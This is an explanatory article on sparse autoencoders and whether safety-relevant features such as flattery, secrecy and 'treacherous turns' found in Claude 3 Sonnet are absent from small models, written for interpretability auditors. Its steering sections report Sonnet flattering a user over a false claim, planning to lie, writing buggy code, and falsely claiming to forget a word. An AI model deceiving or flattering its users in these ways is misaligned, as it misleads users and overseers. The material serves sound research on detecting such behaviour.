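# Safety-relevant sparse autoencoder features reported in large models but not in small ones

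## Sparse autoencoder features and four ways one can be missing from a small model

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few parts drawn from a long list. Researchers call the parts features and the list a dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a city, a language or a bug in code. Some respond to topics related to possible harm, such as lying, flattery, seeking power or making weapons, and are called safety-relevant features.

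*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known collection of safety-relevant features, which came from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic ran for its customers without releasing its weights. Most researchers outside companies like Anthropic work on models they can download, often small ones with fewer than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Anthropic did not run the same search on a small model, so its results don't show that small models lack these features. When a feature seems to be missing from a small model, the gap could lie in the model, the dictionary, the search or the model's behaviour.

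### Directions in the residual stream

Transformer language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Each layer reads the stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers, computes something from them, and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's.

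The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, far fewer than the number of neurons that write to it. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

No single entry has a fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. If the stream holds concepts, it is natural to look for them along directions, meaning particular mixtures of entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to expect them there. A neuron produces a larger output the better its input matches its pattern of weights, and the next layer can pick out a direction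 with one weighted sum. Older evidence comes from word vectors, where taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". The idea remains a hypothesis, and some findings don't fit it well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which needs two dimensions rather than a single direction.

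A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more if the angles may be slightly off. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the number of unit vectors whose pairwise overlaps all stay within $\varepsilon$ can grow like $e^{c\varepsilon^2 n}$, where $c$ is a positive constant (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). These directions interfere, since a reading along one also picks up a little of the others. Interference is low when concepts are rare, because few of them are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. They call this arrangement superposition.

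A narrower residual stream can represent fewer features at the same level of interference, which gives some reason to expect a small model to leave out rare concepts. But width alone is not enough to predict whether a particular concept, such as flattery, will be missing.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. Let $x$ be the activation, the vector of $D$ numbers that the stream holds for one token at one layer, and let the dictionary have $F$ features, with $F$ usually much larger than $D$. The encoder computes a strength for each feature $i$:

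$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector of $D$ learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned number that shifts the threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the stream, $c$ is a learned constant vector, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

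$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the tokens in the training text, and double bars give the length of a vector. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts relative to the first. The formulas come from Templeton and colleagues, with slightly different letters. They multiply each strength by the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that has no penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero.

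This example, adapted from Shi and colleagues, has a two-dimensional stream and three features, which makes it small enough to check by hand. Suppose the model stores French text along $d_1 = (1, 0)$, computer code along $d_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and flattery along $d_3 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The three directions lie 120° apart, and the inner product of any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Let the encoder weights equal the directions, and let $c$ and every $b_i$ be zero.

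A sentence with flattery of strength 2 gives the activation $x = 2d_3 = (-1, -\sqrt{3})$. Its inner products with the three directions are $-1$, $-1$ and $2$. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero and leaves the flattery feature at 2. The decoder then returns $x$ exactly, so the loss is just the activity penalty, $2\lambda$.

A French sentence with French at strength 2 and flattery at strength 1 has an activation of about $(1.5, -0.87)$, and the inner products are $1.5$, $-1.5$ and $0$. The autoencoder gives French at 1.5 but fails to detect the flattery, and the squared reconstruction error is 0.75. If all three concepts occur at equal strength, they cancel, and no method could distinguish the result from an empty activation. The scheme works to the extent that concepts rarely occur together.

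### Labels, steering and probes

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is strongest, and look for what they share. With millions of features, a language model has to read the passages and write the descriptions. A common check is to have a model predict, from the description alone, where the feature will activate in new text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) also describes labelling a feature from the output side, by listing the vocabulary words that best match its direction.

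Both people and models find patterns too easily. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description covering every "stop" earned a high automated score. Shi and colleagues recount a more worrying result from an experiment on BERT, an older language model. Annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest examples for the model's own coordinates, and in 82% of those for randomly chosen directions. A persuasive list of examples is therefore weak evidence that the model has a unit for the concept.

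Reading a feature means measuring its strength while the model runs. Steering means setting that strength to a chosen value, writing the change into the residual stream, and seeing how the output differs. Ablation is steering with the value set to zero. Reading shows only which texts the feature is active on, so testing what its direction does to the output requires steering.

Researchers can train a probe without a dictionary. They name a property, gather examples with and without it, and train a simple classifier, often a single weighted sum, to distinguish the two sets from the raw activations. Probes can find only properties that someone thought to name in advance. They can also succeed for poor reasons, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the main ones. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples, which a control with randomised labels can expose, and probes can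 read a good deal of information even from a network with random weights. Most importantly, a probe's success does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

### Four meanings of "missing"

Suppose researchers report a flattery feature in a large model but not in a small one. Four things could explain this result. Three tests on the same labelled set of flattering and non-flattering examples should tell them apart, if each test works as intended.

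| What is missing | Probe on raw activations | Best feature, or small group of features | Removing the concept's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, from the model | Fails | Fails | Nothing to remove |
| A unit, from the dictionary | Succeeds | Fails | Changes behaviour if the model uses the concept |
| A search or a label | Succeeds | Succeeds | Changes behaviour if the model uses the concept |
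| A role in the model's behaviour | Succeeds | Succeeds | Changes no more than removing random directions |

If the small model does not represent flattery at all, training never gave it the third direction of the toy example, and no dictionary can supply one. People usually seem to mean this when they call a feature absent, and it is the hardest of the four to establish. A failed probe shows only that the concept could not be read with that type of probe, at those layers, on those examples. Shi and colleagues describe a case where two concepts share a single dimension, one raising the activation and the other lowering it. The best linear probe explains half the variance of each concept, however rare the two become, while a probe that includes a ReLU is nearly perfect. A claim that a model lacks a concept should rest on probes at several layers, at least one of them non-linear.

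The model may instead represent flattery while the dictionary has no unit for it. If we delete the third feature from the toy autoencoder and feed it the flattering sentence again, the two remaining inner products are both $-1$, so every strength is zero and the reconstruction is blank, yet a plain weighted sum along $d_3$ still gives 2. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a good reason to expect such gaps. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they derive that dictionaries of growing size recover the most prevalent concepts in their training text first, so a concept that is rare in that text may need a bigger dictionary or different text. The direct test is to train such a dictionary on the unchanged model. If a flattery unit then appears and passes the check on the labelled examples, the model already represented flattery.

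Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so equal width does not mean equal coverage. Width can also overstate how many units are in use. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the units in their experiments were dead, meaning that they never fired on a large sample of text. A feature can also be present but fail to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Shi and colleagues describe a feature for words beginning with S that stayed silent on "short" because a feature for that particular word fired instead. Testing small groups of features as well as single ones guards against some of these problems.

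The feature may exist in the small model, but nobody looked for it or an automated description mislabeled it. The remedy is to search by examples instead of labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) rank features by how much their average strength differs between examples that have a property and examples that lack it. A high-ranking feature may still be unrelated to the property, so it needs to be checked on fresh examples. When they ranked features for spotting the phrase "living room", one of the top eight responded to materials for scientific experiments. The large and small models also need the same search, because otherwise a difference in results may only reflect a difference in effort.

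Finally, the unit may exist and fire at the right moments but have no effect on what the model does. Suppose the next layer of the toy model reads the stream only along $(\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2})$. The inner product of that direction with French is about 0.87, with code about $-0.87$, and with flattery exactly zero. A probe on the stream easily finds flattery, but the next layer receives no information about it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in a real model, where a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in about 74% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, against roughly 2% by chance.

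Removing a feature is a better test of whether the model uses it than amplifying it. Pushing a feature far above its normal range can change the output on texts where the feature was never active, but this shows only that later layers can respond to the direction. Removal shows whether the behaviour depended on the feature. The effect should be compared with that of removing the same number of random directions, a control that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) traces to Elazar and colleagues. In such removal experiments, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe reads a property and how much the task depends on it. A null result is ambiguous, because other directions may carry the same information, or the model may never have flattered anyone in the test, leaving no flattery to remove.

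### Why the difference matters to auditors

An audit is an investigation of a model for hidden or harmful tendencies, and the audits discussed here use access to the model's internal activity. Auditors outside the companies can seldom examine the internals of a production model, and Anthropic did not disclose even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. These auditors can build and test their methods on small open models and hope that the methods carry over to production models. When a feature is missing from a small model, what they should do next depends on why it is missing.

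An auditor can find a feature that lacks a label with some searching, but adding a missing unit takes computing, possibly a lot of it. According to Shi and colleagues, Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 dictionaries for three models, took over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3. An auditor who already knows what to look for may be able to skip this step, since Kantamneni and colleagues found across 113 classification tasks that ordinary probes did better on average than probes built on features. If the model does not represent the concept, more searching or computing will not help, and the auditor needs a larger open model or access to a closed one.

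The unused feature is probably the easiest to misjudge, because it appears to work. An auditor can find a deception feature in a small model, confirm its label and show that it picks out passages about lying, even if the model has never lied. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Testing a detector only on stories about liars therefore doesn't show whether it would detect a model deceiving its user.

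## Claude 3 Sonnet and the one-layer model before it

The comparison between large and small models starts with two studies by Anthropic's interpretability team. In October 2023 the team analyzed a language model with a single layer. In May 2024 it published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which it also posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. Sonnet had been on sale since March 2024, and the team studied the same version that customers were using. That version had been fine-tuned, a later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

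Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They chose this point because the residual stream is narrower than the MLP layers, so dictionaries take less compute to train, and because they expected the middle of the model to hold its more abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries' training data resembled Sonnet's pretraining text and included no images or conversations in Sonnet's chat format.

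### How the team searched

Nobody can read through 34 million features, so the team searched for the ones it wanted. The simplest method was to write one prompt about a concept and look at which features were strongest on a chosen word. These features often concerned punctuation or grammar, so the team switched to sets of prompts, keeping only features that were active on every prompt about the concept and inactive on a contrasting set. Claude models wrote some of the prompts, for topics such as AIs pretending to be good. For insecure code, the team fitted a linear classifier to feature strengths on a small dataset of safe and vulnerable programs. It also looked at features whose directions were similar to those of interesting features it had already found.

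Another method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated effect on the output. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the scores of two candidates, for instance "sad" and "happy". The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = f_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i \cdot \nabla_x \Delta\bigr)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's strength and $d_i$ its direction, as before. The gradient $\nabla_x \Delta$ tells how $\Delta$ responds to a small push on the residual stream, and its inner product with $d_i$ tells how $\Delta$ responds to a push along this feature. Multiplying by the strength estimates how much $\Delta$ would fall if the feature were set to zero. In two worked examples, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between these estimates and the effects of actually removing the features. The correlation between a feature's strength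 and its effect was only 0.12. When Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the Los Angeles Lakers feature was among the five whose removal mattered most, but it ranked 70th by strength.

Attribution also identified a feature involved in refusals. When asked how to make methamphetamine, Sonnet begins its answer with "I cannot". The feature that contributed most to "cannot" is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

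### What they found

The table lists six of the safety-relevant features. The last column gives the effect of raising the feature, where the study shows an example.

| Feature | Dictionary | Strongest examples | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 1 million | Dialogue flattering emperors and masters | Extravagant praise for a false claim |
| Secrecy | 1 million | Black operations, secret court orders, anonymous giving | Sonnet plans, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
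| Unsafe code | 1 million | Security vulnerabilities | Sonnet writes a program with a memory bug |
| Treacherous turns | 34 million | People and companies that drop a pretence once they have what they want | No example |
| Biding time | 34 million | Characters waiting for the right moment to take revenge | No example |
| Biological weapons | 34 million | Discussions of disease agents as weapons | No example |

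Some of the feature names sound more alarming than the texts that activate the features. "Treacherous turn" is a term from AI safety for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. But the feature's strongest examples include a company that changes its conduct after a takeover, an online platform that fills up with advertising once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who might break a promise after a confession. An appendix describes the feature as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event, which fits these examples better. The unsafe code feature also responds to pictures of people getting around security measures, even though the dictionary's training included no images.

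### Two steering results

When the team steered a feature to a value $v$, it left everything else in the stream alone, including the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The new activation is

$$x' = x + \bigl(v - f_i(x)\bigr)\, d_i$$

The researchers applied steering at every token and expressed $v$ as a multiple of the feature's highest strength in the dictionary's training text. Interesting results usually required values above 1, outside the feature's normal range. They suspect this is because related features usually rise together, whereas steering changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the output typically becomes nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

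In the sycophancy example, a user claims to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses", and asks what Sonnet thinks of it. Sonnet normally replies that the saying is a well-known idiom dating back to at least the 1800s, explains what it means, and adds that it is a good saying even if the user did not invent it. With the praise feature at five times its maximum, Sonnet calls the saying "a brilliant and insightful expression of wisdom", credits the user with a gift for profound statements, and predicts that the saying will go down in history among the greatest ever spoken. It ends by calling the user "an unmatched genius" and professing to be humbled in their presence. This reply omits the correction, so the feature changed the facts in the answer as well as its tone.

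In the second example, Sonnet told an untruth without any steering. When a user gave it a word and asked it to forget the word, Sonnet reliably answered as if it had. A transformer can't do this, because the word is still in the text it reads for each new token. The researchers looked at which features were active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set it to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

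The forgetting case is the more interesting of the two for auditors because Sonnet produced the behaviour on its own, but it is also harder to interpret. The conflict feature was already active when Sonnet gave the false answer, so its ordinary strength was not enough to prevent that answer. Raising the feature until Sonnet tells the truth does not show that it answered falsely because the feature was too weak.

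Both results are single demonstrations, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the Sonnet steering experiments as qualitative. Templeton and colleagues made one comparison with a simpler method, using seven cases where feature steering had worked. For each case, they built a steering direction without a dictionary by subtracting the average activation on one or two contrasting examples from the average on one or two examples of the concept. Two of these directions worked about as well as the features, and five did not, including those for sycophancy and secrecy. The test favours the features because it included only cases where they had already worked, and Templeton and colleagues note that the simpler method might catch up with more examples.

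### The one-layer model

The earlier model was a tiny transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They chose it because it probably had few features to find, needed little compute even for long training, and let them calculate almost directly how each feature affected the next-token prediction. Their dictionaries decomposed the outputs of the 512 neurons, not the residual stream. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the detailed work used one with 4,096.

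"Towards Monosemanticity", the paper on the one-layer model, looks most closely at features that respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. These were chosen partly because a simple rule can recognise each kind of text. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active. With that feature fixed at its maximum, the model continued a list of numbers with text in Arabic script. Repeating the whole process on a second model, identical except for its random starting point, produced a very similar Arabic feature.

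Many other features represent a common word in a particular context. One of the wider dictionaries has more than a hundred features for "the" alone. One of these responds to "the" in mathematical prose and makes words like "denominator" more likely to follow. Other features predict the "19" in "COVID-19", or pieces of a legal disclaimer found in many software licences. There are features for Canada, Australia and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians.

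Bricken and colleagues also compared their features with those Goh and colleagues had reported in models of images and text. They found some that respond to particular people, but only in narrow contexts, and none clearly like the emotion neurons in that earlier work. This is the closest they come to reporting that a human concept was absent, and they based it on browsing the features, not on testing the model on emotional text.

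Templeton and colleagues wrote that the one-layer model's features "reflected a very shallow knowledge of the world". Their example was a feature that predicts biology nouns after "the" in a text about biology. They expected Sonnet's features to show deeper knowledge because Sonnet was much larger and more sophisticated, so they looked for this and found a good example in a feature for errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on misspellings in English prose. It also fired on division by zero. When they set the feature to a large negative value on a program with a bug, Sonnet predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

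That is strong evidence of an abstract feature in Sonnet. It doesn't show whether the feature requires a model of Sonnet's size, because the team ran no such tests on the one-layer model or any model of intermediate size.

### Why the two studies cannot show an absence

Anthropic put the contrast more strongly in its public summary of the Sonnet work. It called the earlier model's features "rather superficial" and said those in Sonnet have "a depth, breadth, and abstraction reflecting Sonnet's advanced capabilities". Anthropic was describing features in general, and comparing Sonnet with a single model that it calls a toy. It did not go as far as claiming that safety-relevant features, such as those for deception or flattery, appear only in large models.

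To support that claim, the studies would have to differ mainly in model size. They differ in nearly everything.

| | One-layer study, 2023 | Sonnet study, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | One layer | Many layers, number undisclosed |
| Activations read | Outputs of 512 MLP neurons | Residual stream, halfway through |
| Dictionary width | 512 to 131,072 | About 1 million to 34 million |
| Model's training text | The Pile | Anthropic's own mixture |
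| Fine-tuning as an assistant | No | Yes |
| Search | Browsing, plus close study of features easy to define | Prompts, contrast sets, a classifier and attribution, aimed at safety topics |

Each of these differences could produce a gap in the reported features even if model size had no effect. Dictionary width is the easiest to quantify. The praise, secrecy and unsafe code features all came from the smallest Sonnet dictionary, which was eight times as wide as the widest one for the one-layer model and 256 times as wide as the one Bricken and colleagues studied most.

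The smallest Sonnet dictionary had more features than the widest one-layer dictionary, but it may have had fewer relative to the size of the layer being read. The widest one-layer dictionary had 256 features for each neuron. Anthropic has not disclosed the width of Sonnet's residual stream, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online soon after the study, guesses that it has about 12,000 dimensions, as GPT-3 does. That would give the smallest Sonnet dictionary only 83 features per dimension. The absolute number of features probably matters more here, because rare concepts need wide dictionaries, but these two studies don't show whether a million features would have been enough to find a flattery feature in the one-layer model.

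Fine-tuning is probably a weaker explanation for the features themselves. Templeton and colleagues mention that their method also works on Sonnet before fine-tuning, and the dictionaries were not trained on chat conversations. But fine-tuning matters a lot for the steering results. The roses example requires a model that can hold a conversation and would normally correct its user. The one-layer model could do neither, so the same test would have failed on it even if it had a good flattery feature.

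The difference in search alone prevents a conclusion, because the Sonnet team did not run its safety prompts on the one-layer model, and neither study reports a probe for deception or flattery there. Other researchers could run these tests. Bricken and colleagues published the features of 90 dictionaries in an online browser, and Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated the core of their experiment on an open one-layer model, released two of his autoencoders with a tutorial. Nanda's replication also gives a reason to be careful when counting features. More than half of the features in his dictionary were extremely rare and had almost the same encoder weights, so the dictionary contained far fewer distinct detectors than its width implied.

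It would not be surprising if the one-layer model lacked a concept such as deception, because recognising a lie often means comparing what someone says with what they know, and a model with one attention layer has little opportunity to combine information in that way. But that would be a fact about very shallow models. The small models that outside auditors use can have billions of parameters and dozens of layers, and on most rows of the table they are much closer to Sonnet than to the one-layer model.

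### What the authors warned against

Templeton and colleagues were not surprised to find these features. Sonnet's training text must have contained many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, and they argue that learning to predict such varied text should encourage features for all of them. The same argument applies to a small model trained on similar text. Some of the passages that illustrate Sonnet's features come from The Pile, the dataset used to train the one-layer model, so that model had much the same chance to learn about flattery.

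"Scaling Monosemanticity" also warns against reading intent into a feature. The researchers asked Sonnet how it was doing or what was going on in its head, then filtered out features that also responded to a question about the weather. The strongest remaining features included one for insincere replies like "I'm fine" and another for an artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The paper suggests mundane explanations, for example that Sonnet uses features for harmful AI when it explains that its training was meant to make it harmless.

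Steering results can also be mistaken for evidence of how a model normally behaves. When researchers set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between writing racist abuse and expressing disgust at itself for it. The researchers found this unnerving, but they stress that it does not mean Sonnet would say racist things in normal use. Anthropic says the praise feature's presence means only that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

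Templeton and colleagues write that their study "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many look as if they might be. They thought the better question was when the features become active, for instance during a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety training. They left that question to later work, and Anthropic has since used features in audits of its own models.

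### Can the method find a feature named in advance?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the critique that guessed at Sonnet's width, welcomes the study but doubts that dictionaries can give auditors what they need. Templeton and colleagues measured how often a concept is present when its feature is active. But an auditor worried about deception, for example, needs to know how likely the dictionary is to contain a deception feature at all, given that the concept matters to the model. The critique calls these "called-shot" features, a term from pool, and argues that the Sonnet study gives ample evidence that current dictionaries miss them.

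The study's appendix lists 22 safety-relevant features from the smallest dictionary. The critique reports related entries for 7 of them among the features listed from the largest. None seemed to correspond to the features for betrayal, political revolution or spying on someone. According to the critique, if a dictionary 32 times as wide loses two thirds of the features, then whether a particular feature appears may depend on the random numbers that training starts from.

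A commenter replied that the appendix was never meant to be complete, and was 80% confident of finding counterparts for at least some of the missing 15, given access to Anthropic's map of the features. The critic conceded that this was plausible but wondered how the team had picked the features, since some pairs in the two lists match very closely. The commenter's argument is stronger, because the count compares selected features rather than the full dictionaries. It also depends on judgement about what counts as a match. A feature about phishing is counted as unmatched, for example, although the list from the largest dictionary includes one for scam and spam emails.

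The one-layer study offers some evidence on the role of chance. Bricken and colleagues matched each feature in their main dictionary with the most similar one from the second model, which had started from different random numbers. The median correlation between a feature's activity and its match's was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons, so a typical feature reappears in some form. But half the features had correlations below 0.72, and the few features an auditor cares about may well be among the rare ones.

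The forgetting example illustrates both sides of the dispute. The team wanted to understand an untrue statement by the model and noticed a feature for internal conflict, which it says it might not have predicted. Being able to find such a feature is a real advantage over a probe, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to know whether a dictionary would have shown a particular kind of deception.

The critique also objected to naming features after their strongest examples. By its reading of Anthropic's chart, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strong enough to be clearly about the bridge less than 10% of the time it is active, and the median text that activates it is unrelated to the bridge. This hardly matters for steering, because the researcher sets the feature high anyway, but it matters a lot for monitoring. An alarm tied to the code error feature would go off constantly at a low threshold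 and miss real errors at a high one. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that their features become less specific at low strengths, but argued that the strongest activations have the most effect on behaviour. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on the texts it should cover.

Another commenter gave the most practical reply to the called-shot objection. The commenter's team had trained a dictionary only on chess data, using a small open model fine-tuned on chess, and every feature they found was about chess. The commenter advised training the dictionary on plenty of text that shows the concept you care about, including safety concepts. The critic agreed that this sounded right and proposed a simple test: train dictionaries on different mixtures of English and Arabic and see when a feature for Arabic appears. The same approach would work for flattery in a small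 model.

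## Three dictionaries of different sizes on one model

Templeton and colleagues trained all three of their dictionaries on the same layer of Sonnet, so when a feature appears in a larger dictionary but not in a smaller one, the difference can't come from the model.

The three dictionaries differ less in their number of active features than their widths suggest, because most features in the largest one never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

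| Dictionary | Width | Dead | Alive (approximate) | San Francisco features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many alive features. Some of the features counted as dead may just be rare. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size.

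### Features that split and features that are new

The San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary becomes two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The new features point in similar directions to the old one but respond to narrower topics. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern, which they called feature splitting, in the one-layer model, where a feature for base64 text split into three. Splitting does little to hinder a search, because someone looking for a San Francisco feature will find at least one in any of the three dictionaries.

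Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries but none in the same region of the smallest, where even the nearest features seemed unrelated. A researcher with only the smallest dictionary might have concluded that Sonnet had no concept of an earthquake.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a method called stitching to tell the two cases apart. They add a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one for the same model and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the concept, and adding the feature counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut they treat a feature as new if no feature in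 the smaller dictionary has a similar direction.

They applied this to GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features. Of the 1,536 features, 657 (about 43%) had no close match in the smaller dictionary. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary was therefore losing some information about "make sure", not just describing it more coarsely. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a lower share of new features, about one third when the width doubles.

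Some of the remaining features combine several older features rather than simply splitting one. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, but a large one may learn nine, one for each combination. With nine, a blue square needs only one active feature instead of two, which lowers the activity penalty, but the dictionary has gained no new concept.

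To look for such combinations in GPT-2 small, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It broke an Albert Einstein feature into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. These parts resembled features in small dictionaries trained directly on the model. But the second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the wide dictionary's features are more than mixtures of these parts.

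A wider dictionary can even make some features worse. The feature for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short" is an example of absorption, which becomes more severe as dictionaries grow, according to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Shi and colleagues describe how a very narrow dictionary can instead merge concepts that tend to occur together into one feature, which they call hedging. An auditor who wants a single, reliable deception feature may therefore do best with a dictionary of intermediate width.

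### London boroughs and the frequency rule

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries covered a subject. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that activated most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. A feature for mid-century physicists, with Feynman as one example, would not count.

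Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. The search may have missed a few, for instance where the right feature ranked sixth or had a vague description. Sonnet may also retrieve some boroughs in layers the dictionary wasn't trained on. Since Sonnet could name even the boroughs that had no feature, a missing feature is weak evidence that a model lacks the corresponding information.

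The team then looked at what determines whether a concept gets a feature. They took between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common names nearly always had a feature, very rare ones almost never did, and larger dictionaries covered rarer names.

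Let $p$ be the frequency of a concept per token and $A$ the number of alive features. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of its own feature at a frequency slightly below

$$p = \frac{1}{A}$$

When the team multiplied each concept's frequency $p$ by the number of alive features $A$, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, so $pA$ is the useful quantity. A dictionary probably has a feature for a concept if $pA$ is well above 1 and probably lacks one if $pA$ is well below 1.

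A concept that appears once in 5 million tokens has $p = 2 \times 10^{-7}$. With about 1 million alive features, $pA$ is 0.2, so the concept is roughly five times too rare to have an even chance of getting a feature. The 4-million dictionary has a $pA$ of about 0.5, which makes its chance a little worse than even. With 12 million alive features, $pA$ is 2.4, so the dictionary probably has a feature for the concept.

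Public dictionaries are much smaller. The widest one used in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, has about 262,000 features. Even if all of them were alive, $pA$ would be only 0.05 for the same concept, whatever the size of the model. If the rule carries over to other models, the concept would have to be about 19 times as common, or the dictionary about 19 times as wide, for the concept to have an even chance of having a feature.

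### Why rare concepts lose out

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the preference for common concepts from the training loss. Suppose each concept $i$ is either present or absent, and present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. Without a feature for it, the dictionary pays an error of 1 each time the concept appears. With a feature, it pays only the activity penalty $\lambda$. Adding the feature therefore lowers the average loss by

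$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

A dictionary with room for $N$ features does best by covering the $N$ most common concepts. The calculation assumes that concepts don't interfere with one another and that training finds the best allocation. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reached a similar ordering by a different method.

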